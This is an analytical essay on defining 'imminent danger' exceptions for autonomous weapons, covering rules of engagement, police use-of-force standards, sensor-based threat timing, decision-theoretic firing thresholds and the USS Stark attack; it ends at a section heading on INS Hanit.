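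A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, that would "preclude or impede" the mission of American forces. Either a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent permits self-defence.

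The American rules set no time limit for imminence. Under them, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and troops at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent from the facts they know at the time. Unlike Webster's formula, which leaves no moment for deliberation, the rules allow for time to deliberate, and call for a warning and a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". Troops may use force only while the threat continues, and the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what is required.

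There is good reason for the looser wording, because a soldier who watches a man set up a mortar should not have to wait until he fires the first shell. But the same words can cover a man carrying a pipe. Gaston (2017) found that an expansive view of hostile intent gives soldiers flexibility against critical threats but can also lead them to treat too many people as threats. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2016) examined the definition and cited a report that the Pentagon had scheduled a revision of the rules, but the 2005 text was still in use ten years later.

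### The police standard

The United Nations adopted its Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against a person to defend themselves or others from "the imminent threat of death or serious injury". It also allows them to use firearms to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient, and officers may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

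This standard is narrower than the American military one, because a threat to property or to the success of a mission does not justify shooting anyone. An officer may respond to an emergency on the street, but under Principle 8 governments may not use a public emergency to justify departing from the rules. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

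### San Francisco's police robots

In 2022, San Francisco tried to write a rule of this kind for police robots. These were not autonomous weapons, because officers operate them by remote control and would have made any decision to kill. The case is still useful because the city went from a flat ban to an emergency exception and back to a ban within a few weeks.

California law requires police forces to get their local governing body's approval for policies on certain equipment. Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the city's draft policy: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local (2022) reported that the police struck it out the following week and replaced it with wording that allowed robots as a deadly force option only when "risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers" was imminent and outweighed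 "any other force option available".

It is unclear how a risk can outweigh a force option, so an officer would have had to guess what to compare. A later version, which The Robot Report quotes, was easier to apply. It required that there be an imminent risk to life and that officers be unable to "subdue the threat after using alternative force options or de-escalation tactics".

The San Francisco Police Department proposed using a robot to deliver an explosive charge to breach a building that held a violent or armed person. The charge was meant to incapacitate or disorient that person, but it could kill. The robots carried no guns, and the department had no plans to add any. According to its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could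 authorise such a use.

Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reported that an assistant chief told the supervisors a robot might have been useful in the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting. The gunman fired from a hotel room for about ten minutes, and police broke in roughly an hour after he stopped. While he was firing, the danger was imminent by any definition, but officers could hardly have obtained a senior officer's approval and brought up a robot in time. They could have done both in the hour that followed, but the firing had stopped by then, so whether the danger was still imminent depended on what they believed was happening in the room.

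The board approved the policy 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022. After a week of protest, it voted unanimously on 6 December to ban robots from using deadly force. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) noted that the board also sent the question back to a committee and could still allow such force in limited cases.

### Why the law of armed conflict does not ask for imminence

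The law of armed conflict makes combatants lawful targets because of their status, so a soldier does not need to show that an enemy combatant is about to attack. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or driving a supply truck 50 km from the front, but not one who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected except while they directly take part in the fighting. An attacker must also take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

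Under the American rules, likewise, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops "need not observe a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent" before attacking it. The following table applies three of the standards to the same people. The last column is for a war in which each of them is an enemy combatant.

| Situation | US self-defence rules | UN police standard | Law of armed conflict |
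|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter aims a rifle at a soldier | Yes, hostile intent | Yes, if nothing less would work | Yes |
| A fighter buries a bomb for tomorrow's convoy | Arguable | Only if arrest and other means would fail | Yes |
| A fighter sleeps in a barracks | No, unless declared hostile | No | Yes |

An "imminent danger" clause can therefore restrict an autonomous weapon more than the law does. Suppose a warship's automatic mode may engage only missiles that are approaching the ship. The law permits an attack on an enemy patrol boat that is sailing away 30 km off, but the crew would have to approve it. States may limit themselves in this way through their rules of engagement, although such rules may never permit more than the law does, as a handbook of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law states. The law does not require imminence, but that is not a reason to reject the clause.

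The phrase "imminent danger" can also loosen controls. CBS News explains that US Africa Command divides its air strikes into deliberate and defensive ones. Deliberate strikes go through several layers of vetting and legal review, while defensive strikes are for cases where American or partner forces are "in imminent danger from hostile forces". The more broadly a commander reads those words, the more strikes count as defensive.

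### What sensors can measure

A radar measures where an object is and, over several looks, how fast it is moving and in which direction. From these a computer can work out how close the object will come. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. If neither changes course or speed, the object reaches its closest point of approach after a time

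t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and its distance from the ship at that moment is

d = |**r** + **v**t|

The product **r** · **v** is negative while the object is approaching, which makes t positive. A negative t means the object has already passed. If d is close to zero, the object is on a collision course and t is the time to impact.

The sensors can also detect emissions. A search radar sweeps the whole sky, whereas a radar that guides a missile stays fixed on its target, so a ship that detects a steady beam from a known type of guidance radar has strong evidence of an attack. Detecting no beam is only weak evidence that there is no attack, because some missiles home on heat or on the ship's own transmissions. Transponder replies are also evidence, and they include the standard codes that civil pilots can use to report an emergency, a radio failure or a hijacking.

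How might a designer turn these readings into "imminent"? One answer comes close to Webster's "no moment for deliberation". Danger is imminent when a person no longer has time to decide:

t_impact ≤ t_decide + t_fire

Here t_decide is the time a person needs to approve a shot, and t_fire is how long before impact the weapon must fire for the shot to work. If the crew needs 15 seconds, as Prengaman and colleagues assumed, and the weapon must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, danger becomes imminent 25 seconds before impact. A missile flying at 900 metres per second is then 22.5 km away, one at 300 metres per second is 7.5 km away, and a propeller drone at 50 metres per second is 1.25 km away.

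Oddly, this definition gives machines more freedom when a navy trains its officers badly, because a slow crew meets the condition earlier than a fast one. The definition also can't express the American idea of a threat that is imminent but not immediate. For the man setting up a mortar, for example, there is no time to impact to calculate, because he has not fired anything.

A more serious problem is that every quantity in the formula describes when an object would reach the ship if it were attacking, and none measures whether it is attacking. How much this matters depends on what else the object could be, as the following cases show.

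### An airliner near a warship

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 10,000 metres and 250 metres per second. It is 40 km from a warship, measured along the surface, and its route will take it 3 km to one side of the ship. It reaches its closest point after about 160 seconds. If the radar's estimate of its heading is off by 5 degrees, the predicted path shifts by about 3.5 km, enough to make the airliner appear to be heading directly over the ship.

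A height limit would spare this airliner, but it would also exclude some anti-ship missiles, which approach high and then dive. Airliners near an airport also fly much lower, descending through 1,500 metres nearly 30 km from the runway on a standard approach. The radar of a ship anchored under the flight path would show an object getting closer, losing height and heading almost straight for the ship.

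Other evidence is better, since the airliner is probably transmitting a civil code and following a published route, and its pilots are probably listening to a radio. Under the American rules, forces are to identify unknown aircraft by any available means, including radio calls and a comparison with flight plans, and to send a fighter to look at them when feasible. With 160 seconds, a crew could try some of these, though a fighter would have to be nearby already. The crew could still get it wrong, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But an airliner usually broadcasts what it is, and a machine can usefully check that.

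### A drone returning to its own base

A surveillance drone returning to base with a dead transponder and no radio link could produce the same track as an enemy attack drone aimed at the hangars. Both would fly straight towards the base at 50 metres per second, losing height, with a closest point of approach of zero.

The defenders therefore need information besides motion to settle the question. They could compare the track with the unit's flight schedule, or require returning drones to fly down a narrow corridor at a set height and make a particular turn. If the link still works, they could order their own drone to turn and see whether the object on the radar turns too. At 5 km the drone is 100 seconds away, which leaves time for a telephone call. These measures fail if the schedule is wrong or the drone has blown off course, and an enemy who has watched the base for a week may know the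 corridor.

American policy for military bases at home has moved away from tests based on time to impact. Guidance signed by the Secretary of Defense in December 2025 lets commanders act beyond the base's fence line. RTTNews' *Inter-Agency Task Force Announces Guidance To Counter Drone Threats* (2026) reported that a drone flying without authorisation counts as a surveillance threat even before it reaches the perimeter. A computer can check a list of authorised flights more easily than it can judge intent. However, a surveillance threat is much weaker than imminent danger to life, and a friendly drone missing from the list looks like an intruder.

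### A person running towards a checkpoint

A man appears 50 metres from a checkpoint and runs towards it at 5 metres per second, so he will arrive in 10 seconds. He may be carrying a bomb, fleeing from someone with a gun or trying to get help for an injured child. He has no transponder and emits no signal that would distinguish these cases. A camera can measure his speed and might recognise a rifle in his hands, but it cannot detect explosives under a coat.

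Measuring speed more accurately does not help distinguish bombers from frightened people if both run at the same speeds. Direction may also be a poor guide to who is a threat if soldiers read both approach and flight as hostile. Gaston found that in Afghanistan some civilians died because they came too close to checkpoints or convoys, and others because they ran away when international forces approached. People also died while tending irrigation ditches and crops.

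The soldiers can shout a warning and watch what he does. If the warning takes 3 seconds and they wait another 2 for him to respond, they have 5 seconds and 25 metres left. If he stops, they have learned something useful. If he keeps running, he may be an attacker, or he may be deaf, terrified or unable to understand the language. A barrier that slows him or protects the soldiers while they wait would help more than a better speed sensor.

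### Can a machine judge intent?

The American definition requires *demonstrated* hostile intent, which means behaviour that someone can observe. It does not require reading intentions, which critics of autonomous weapons often argue a machine cannot do. People cannot do this either. A soldier at the checkpoint sees the same running man that a machine would, and an officer on a warship usually sees less, because he looks at symbols that a computer has drawn from the radar data.

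This reply is correct, and the Afghan deaths show how badly people can misread behaviour, but that does not mean a machine could apply the American rules. Under those rules, commanders are to use their best judgement and consider intelligence and the political and military situation. The rules also state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent", but a programmer has to supply something like a list or train software on examples of hostile intent. The released copy contains general guidance, but most of the specific indicators are withheld.

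The rules do list factors to consider before firing at an aircraft in self-defence. These include:

- difficulty in identifying it, by eye or electronically
- the presence of civilian aircraft
- the need to give defectors safe passage
- the chance that the aircraft is in distress or its crew is lost
- whether it is a crewed aircraft or a drone
- the chance that hijackers have taken control or that nobody is in control

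A computer could assess some items on this list, since it can read a distress code and estimate how crowded the airspace is. But a defector's aircraft may fly exactly like an attacker's, and its pilot has good reason to stay off the radio. An officer who knows that a foreign air force is collapsing might expect defectors that morning, and would interpret the same radar track using knowledge that nobody had programmed into the machine.

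Designers could give machines more of this knowledge, and recent AI systems can take in news reports and intelligence summaries as well as tracks. This weakens the claim that only people can use context. The defector is still a problem because his motion and silence fit both explanations. An officer might guess wrong too, but can at least ask a question nobody planned for, or accept some risk while waiting for the answer.

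The argument over intent matters least for incoming missiles. There is no innocent explanation for a missile flying at a ship, so once sensors have identified an object as a missile, its path and speed are nearly enough to show imminent danger. For aircraft and people, it is harder to establish what they are doing, and this cannot be determined from a time to impact.

### Self-defence with nobody aboard

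All of these definitions allow force to protect people. The dispute is about whether an armed sea drone with no crew may fire to protect only itself in peacetime, for example when a foreign patrol boat comes alongside. In a war the question hardly arises, because the drone may attack an enemy boat whether or not the boat threatens it. The question is also easier if the drone is guarding a crewed ship, since American self-defence rules cover other American forces nearby.

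Those who would allow force can cite the American rules, under which a hostile act can be directed against designated property and includes force that impedes the mission of American forces. Foreign forces also commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the recovery of specified government property at sea, and American forces may respond with proportionate measures. Supporters might add that without some right to resist, anyone with a small boat could seize expensive drones.

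The argument against extending self-defence to drones starts from who holds the right. According to an article by the Royal Australian Navy, a corporal under fire has an inherent right to defend himself against an imminent threat to life, whatever the rules of engagement say. Under Australian policy, however, those rules can modify or cancel a frigate captain's right to defend the ship as a unit. A drone has nobody aboard to hold the corporal's right, so its operators could at most rely on unit self-defence, which a government can limit. American doctrine gives this argument less support because under it unit commanders always retain the right and obligation to defend their units, but it does not follow that an empty boat is a unit.

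Lawyers also disagree about the drone's legal status. When China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, the Pentagon called it "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" (quoted in Navy Legal, 2026). Other states may not board or seize a vessel with sovereign immunity. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be "manned by a crew", and the University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* expects state practice to settle what this means for a ship with nobody on it.

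In *What's in a name?*, Tuckett, a Royal Navy lawyer, asks whether the sea drones used in the Black Sea are vessels or merely equipment and weapons. The classification matters because a weapon needs a legal review before a state adopts it, while a ship has rights of navigation. Establishing that a drone has immunity would not settle whether a state may use force over it, because a state can have the right to demand its drone back without having the right to kill the sailors who took it. China returned the drone within days, after a protest.

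*Legal Issues Relating to Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Norris, 2013) examined such craft for the US Naval War College. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) found that legal and policy questions about their design and use were still open.

The American rules for satellites, nearly all of which are uncrewed, suggest a reasonable compromise. Any commander who controls a satellite may protect it passively, for example by moving it, turning it or switching it off. If force is necessary, its effects should preferably be local, temporary and reversible. A sea drone could similarly sound an alarm, speed away, erase its data or disable itself. Firing on a boarding party to save the drone is much harder to justify, unless losing it would endanger people, for example because it carries explosives that the boarders could use. A clause that allows a weapon to fire in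 "imminent danger" should therefore state who must be in danger, or a programmer may include danger to the weapon itself.

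## Choosing the threshold for an emergency exception

Sensors can rarely prove that an object is attacking, so whoever writes an emergency exception has to decide how probable an attack must be before the weapon can fire without a person's approval. Decision theory has a formula for the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from false engagements and missed threats, but the result is unreliable if the inputs are inaccurate.

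### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a track is an attack, given everything the sensors show. Let F be the cost of a false engagement and M the cost of a missed threat, in the same unit. If the weapon fires, it makes a mistake only when the track is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does not fire, the expected cost is pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

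which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, and people also apply it outside warfare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for computer security alerts, where a missed attack counts ten times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 9.1%. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on donated kidneys, a miss counts half as much as a false alarm, so the threshold rises to two-thirds.

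F and M are differences between the outcomes of firing and holding back. TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* gives a more general version of the rule, with a separate loss for each combination of decision and truth, including firing at a real attack. Suppose a missile that hits a ship would kill 50 sailors on average, and an interceptor stops 80% of missiles. If the attack is real, holding back leads to 40 more deaths on average than firing, so M is 40. The threshold then depends on which harmless objects could be nearby. If they are the navy's own two-seat jets, F is 2 and the threshold is 2/42, or about 4.8%. If they are airliners with 300 people aboard, F is 300 and the threshold is 300/340, or about 88%.

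### Base rates

The rest of this illustration uses the jets, so a miss costs 20 times as much as a false engagement. Suppose the ship's sensor raises an alarm for 99% of attacks and for 1% of harmless tracks. To find p, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are attacks. On a quiet patrol it might be 1 in 1,000, and in a raid 1 in 10. For every 100,000 tracks, the results are:

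| | Patrol | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Alarms for attacks | 99 | 9,900 |
| Alarms for harmless tracks | 999 | 900 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 9% | 92% |

The sensor is equally good in both columns, but on patrol there are so many harmless tracks that 1% of them far outnumber the attacks.

With a threshold of 4.8%, the weapon should fire on an alarm even on patrol. Firing on every alarm causes 999 false engagements, a loss of 999F, while ignoring every alarm misses 99 threats, a loss of 1,980F. But no navy would keep a weapon that shot down ten of its own jets for every missile. The formula only identifies the better of two bad options, and better evidence would help a navy in this position more than adjusting the threshold.

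Overall accuracy can hide the problem completely, because a weapon that never fired would classify 99.9% of the tracks on patrol correctly and score higher than the sensor. Precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets, is more useful but changes with the base rate. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 85% precision and finds 75% of them. If half the vehicles in its test data were targets, its precision would fall to 39% where 1 vehicle in 10 is a target.

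Real base rates can be very low, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If each missile and each flight counts as one track, only about 2% of alarms from the illustration's sensor would be correct. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the weapon should not fire, even though the sensor and the costs are the same as before.

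Patriot was much more selective than this sensor, which would have raised about 410 false alarms over 41,000 flights. Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, or 18% of engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory described as unacceptable. The rule applies to each track separately, so the nine well-founded shots do not justify the two that had little evidence behind them, even though the share of well-founded shots across all engagements, 82%, is far above any threshold discussed here.

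### The rule as a likelihood ratio

It often helps to separate what the sensor contributes from everything else. Let x be the sensor's reading and π the base rate. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of seeing x from an attack, divided by the probability of seeing x from a harmless object. By Bayes' theorem, the rule above is equivalent to firing when

L > (F / M) × (1 − π) / π

An alarm in the illustration has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99. That is enough on patrol, where the required ratio is about 50, but not at the Iraqi base rate, where it is about 228.

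In the raid, the weapon needs a likelihood ratio of only 0.45 to fire. A reading that is equally likely from friend and enemy has a ratio of 1, so the weapon should fire even when the sensors provide no information about an object. It should hold fire only when evidence that the object is harmless brings the ratio below 0.45.

*Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that during hostilities, defenders of an American carrier assumed an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it proved that it was friendly or at least not a threat. NATO's plans for defending a large area against the Warsaw Pact assumed instead that an unknown aircraft might be friendly. The report attributes the difference to the consequences of missing an attacker. An attacker who got past one layer of NATO's defences would meet another, whereas a single attacker could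 disable a carrier. The carrier therefore relied on devices that identify friends, and the area defenders on devices that identify enemies.

Designers can also change how easily the sensor raises an alarm. An appendix on medical screening in the National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information* (2005) sets a test's cutoff to minimize the total harm from false positives and false negatives. Suppose a stricter setting detects 95% of attacks and cuts false alarms to 0.1%. On patrol, it reduces the total harm over 100,000 tracks from 1,019F to about 200F. In the raid, it raises the harm from 2,900F to about 10,090F, because the ship misses 500 attacks instead of 100.

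No single threshold suits all conditions, so somebody has to be able to change it. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an automated system should act and when it should ask for help, calls such a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot batteries in Iraq ran a largely automatic protocol that would have suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

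### A second sensor

Suppose the ship gets a second, equally accurate sensor with independent errors, and fires only if both sensors raise an alarm. On patrol, both sensors detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but they raise only about 10 false alarms together, compared with 999 from one sensor. A double alarm is therefore right about 91% of the time. The ship misses roughly one more attack, but the total harm falls from 1,019F to about 50F.

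In the raid, the same requirement cuts false engagements from 900 to 9 but raises missed attacks from 100 to 199, so total harm rises from 2,900F to nearly 4,000F. A commander who always requires confirmation therefore accepts more harm in a raid in exchange for protection that helps mainly when attacks are rare.

Independence between sensors matters more than their number. Two radars may pick up the same clutter, and two ships may query the same broken transponder. The following table shows how often a double alarm on patrol is right if some of the two sensors' false alarms share a cause.

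| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms per 100,000 tracks | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 108 | 48% |
| 50% | 502 | 16% |
| All | 999 | 9% |

Even a 10% overlap in the errors of two sources removes much of the benefit of checking one against the other. A flight schedule or a radio call is therefore often more useful than a second radar of the same model, because it can be right when the radar is wrong. In Iraq, many Patriot crews lacked such independent checks. The Defense Science Board found that the military friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly and that air defence systems could not reliably match their tracks with one another's.

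A mediocre device can still be useful for confirmation. *Who Goes There* notes that an identification system with 90% reliability is adequate as a last check after existing procedures, but would be "disastrous" in place of them. If existing procedures wrongly clear 1% of friendly vehicles for attack, they make 100 mistakes in 10,000 encounters with friendly vehicles, and an independent check would catch 90 of them. The same check used alone would make 1,000 mistakes.

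### Rare errors over many tracks

A small error rate can still make an accident likely. If the chance of a false engagement is e for each harmless track and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one over n tracks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.01% per track, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 tracks is about 63%. The Defense Science Board used the same reasoning to explain the Patriot accidents. About 60 batteries watched 41,000 flights, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur.

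To keep the chance of any accident below 5% over a million independent observations, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 20 million. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because it would take about 60 million trials without an error to show it with 95% confidence. However, repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent, since a broken transponder is still broken on the next sweep, so counting aircraft gives a better estimate of the number of accidents than counting observations.

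The formula already minimizes the total harm over all tracks, so accumulated error does not by itself call for a higher threshold. A 63% chance of an accident may be acceptable if the same setting stops dozens of missiles, but is much harder to accept over a year of peacetime patrols in which nobody attacks. The formula also assumes that every accident does the same harm. If a second shot at an ally's aircraft would lead the ally to close its bases, F rises after the first shot, and the threshold should rise with it.

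### The value of waiting

So far the weapon has had two choices, but it can also wait for more data. Doctors face the same decision when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

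For a weapon, the main cost of testing is lost interception time. Let c be the chance that the delay makes the shot too late against a real attack. If the ship waits for the second sensor and fires only if that sensor also raises an alarm, the expected cost is

0.01(1 − p)F + p(0.01 + 0.99c)M

The first term is for harmless objects that also set off the second sensor. The second is for attacks that the second sensor misses or that the ship can no longer stop. Comparing this with the costs of firing at once and of not firing gives these thresholds for p, the probability before the second reading arrives:

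| Chance that waiting makes the shot too late | Do not fire below | Fire at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 31% |
| 25% | 0.07% | 16% |
| 75% | 0.20% | 6% |

After one alarm on patrol, p is 9%, and the ship should wait unless the delay would ruin its shot against about half of real attacks. After one alarm in the raid, p is 92%, and waiting is pointless even if the delay would not affect the shot, because the ship would fire whether or not the second sensor sounded. If that sensor stayed silent, p would fall only to 10%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold.

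As a missile gets closer, c rises and the upper threshold falls towards 4.8%. An exception could follow this curve, requiring strong evidence at long range and less near the last moment for a useful shot. This suits the decision times calculated earlier for ships, and people already behave similarly. *Who Goes There* includes a Pentagon diagram in which a shooter who feels safe fires only when almost certain of the target, while one who feels in grave danger fires unless convinced not to.

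Waiting helps only up to a point, however. In American tank exercises, crews attacked friendly vehicles less often at shorter ranges, where identification is easier, but the rate rose again at very short range, where crews were fighting in confusion. In air defence training, crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem with warnings. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits Pearl Harbor, argues that a warning must come early enough to provide the lead time that the response plans assume.

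### Experiments and air defence models

Much research on air defence deals with two problems related to choosing the threshold. Threat evaluation ranks targets by how dangerous they seem, and weapon assignment matches weapons to targets. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) addresses the ranking. The thesis *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems* tested algorithms for both problems. For assignment, it found that particle swarm optimization was fast enough for up to about ten targets and ten firing units, while other algorithms did better on larger problems.

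Ranking targets by threat does not settle whether to fire at any of them, since a ranking of ten airliners would still put one at the top. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) also takes a set of threats as given. In its model, a commander assigns a fixed number of shots each round, sees which threats the shots stopped, and then assigns the next round. When all threats are equally hard to stop, spreading the shots evenly is the best policy for each of the three goals the paper considers, such as clearing every threat by a deadline. None of these goals accounts for the harm done by shooting at something that is not a threat.

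Experiments with people come closer to testing a threshold. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, participants identified military contacts from several readings on a screen. Some types of contact were more common than others, so the best strategy was to favour the common ones. An aid that combined the readings with the base rates moved participants' thresholds closer to the best values. However, the goal was to be right as often as possible, which treats both errors as equally bad. It is unclear whether the aid would help as much if one error were 20 times as bad as the other.

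Other experiments have varied the quality of the evidence. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) examined how poor vision and the reliability of an identification system affect an infantryman who must quickly decide whether to shoot. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, people worked with or without an automated aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The study looked for people who ignored a useful aid and people who relied on it too much. Either mistake distorts a person's estimate of p, which can lead to a wrong decision even if the threshold is sensible.

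### What the formula leaves out

Commanders, allies and airline passengers will disagree about the values of F and M. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on the screening of air passengers, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows what ratio of F to M a given threshold implies. An officer who wants 90% certainty before firing is treating a false engagement as nine times as bad as a miss, and should be willing to defend that ratio.

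Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that setting a threshold requires base rates as well as values. The base rate is a matter of fact, but often nobody knows it. On patrol, the right response to one alarm changes from firing to holding fire if fewer than about 1 track in 2,000 is hostile, and few navies could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000 in advance. Hammond, of Australia's defence research organisation, favours a method of ranking threats that represents ignorance explicitly. This is more honest than inventing a percentage, but somebody still has to decide what the weapon does when the method returns "unknown".

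The base rate can also change within minutes. After a simulated attack in training, gunners were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Part of that shift is sensible, since more attackers often follow the first, but the gunners had no way of knowing how large the shift should be.

The software's estimate of p may be wrong too. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. If software reports 6% for tracks that turn out to be hostile 3% of the time, it will fire at tracks it should leave alone. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, said the system gave the warning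 its "highest" confidence. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

An enemy who learns the threshold can also make the estimates used to set it inaccurate, for example by making attacks look harmless. A detection rate measured against last year's missiles may then be a large overestimate.

Legal duties do not fit the formula well, because a commander may not trade them off against other considerations. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If an officer had time for a radio call but fired at an object that was 95% likely to be a civilian aircraft, a lower expected number of deaths would not excuse the shot. The proportionality rule does compare expected harm with military advantage, but it applies to attacks on military targets and does not excuse a failure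 to check what the target is. A designer can account for the duty to verify by making the check a separate condition, so that the weapon may not fire while there is still time for the radio call, however high p is.

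## When the exception is too narrow or comes too late

A threshold for firing is useful only if someone has detected the attack and a weapon is ready to stop it. At least one of these conditions was missing in three deadly attacks, on an American frigate, an Israeli corvette and an American outpost in Jordan. Investigators mostly blamed things other than limits on the weapons' authority to fire on their own, although such attacks seem to support widening that authority.

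### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy (2018) released its formal inquiry's findings with the investigators' opinions blacked out, but a U.S. Naval Institute analysis quotes some of the conclusions.

The rules of engagement required crews to ask an unidentified aircraft to identify itself, then to warn it, then to take further steps if it kept coming. An exception let the captain defend the ship against an attack or "the imminent threat of attack", and the rules also stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The ship's Phalanx gun could fire without an operator only if the crew had switched it to automatic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain,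 Glenn Brindel, said that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The inquiry found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack, not in manual.

| Time | Mirage | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 nautical miles away | Radar detects the aircraft; the captain has just left the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | A radar operator asks to send a standard warning; the officer in charge tells him to wait |
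| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 miles | The officer notices the turn and has someone call the captain, who does not answer |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew radios its first warnings; a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | | Both missiles hit |

Four minutes passed between the turn and the first impact, 16 times the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allow for a manual decision. The crew lost those minutes for ordinary reasons. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back. No one was manning the weapons control console, and when an officer finally went to it, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. A lookout's cry of "missile inbound" reached a sailor in the combat information centre but not the officer in charge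 there. Another sailor had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. The captain also believed he had set a higher state of readiness than his watch officers thought they were in.

The watch was slow to react because it expected the Mirage to fly past, as Iraqi aircraft had never attacked an American warship. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, which had struck 40 other ships. But officers had briefed the *Stark* on the danger of an indiscriminate attack, and another American ship had handled the same situation much better three days earlier. When a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*, its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned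 towards the ship, perhaps for unrelated reasons, but these steps had left the *Coontz* far better prepared for an attack.

The inquiry concluded that the rules were sufficient for the *Stark* to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". It also found the ship's weapons sufficient, if the crew used them properly, and accused the captain of "laxness", as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported. The captain and the officer in charge of the watch left the Navy. By then President Reagan had loosened the rules on firing at aircraft, in an announcement the Reagan Library (1987) dates to the day after the attack.

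Switching the gun to automatic might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and the *Stark* held its course until they hit. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis suggests that the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had also turned the ship. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could fire it only in an approved gunnery area.

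### INS Hanit

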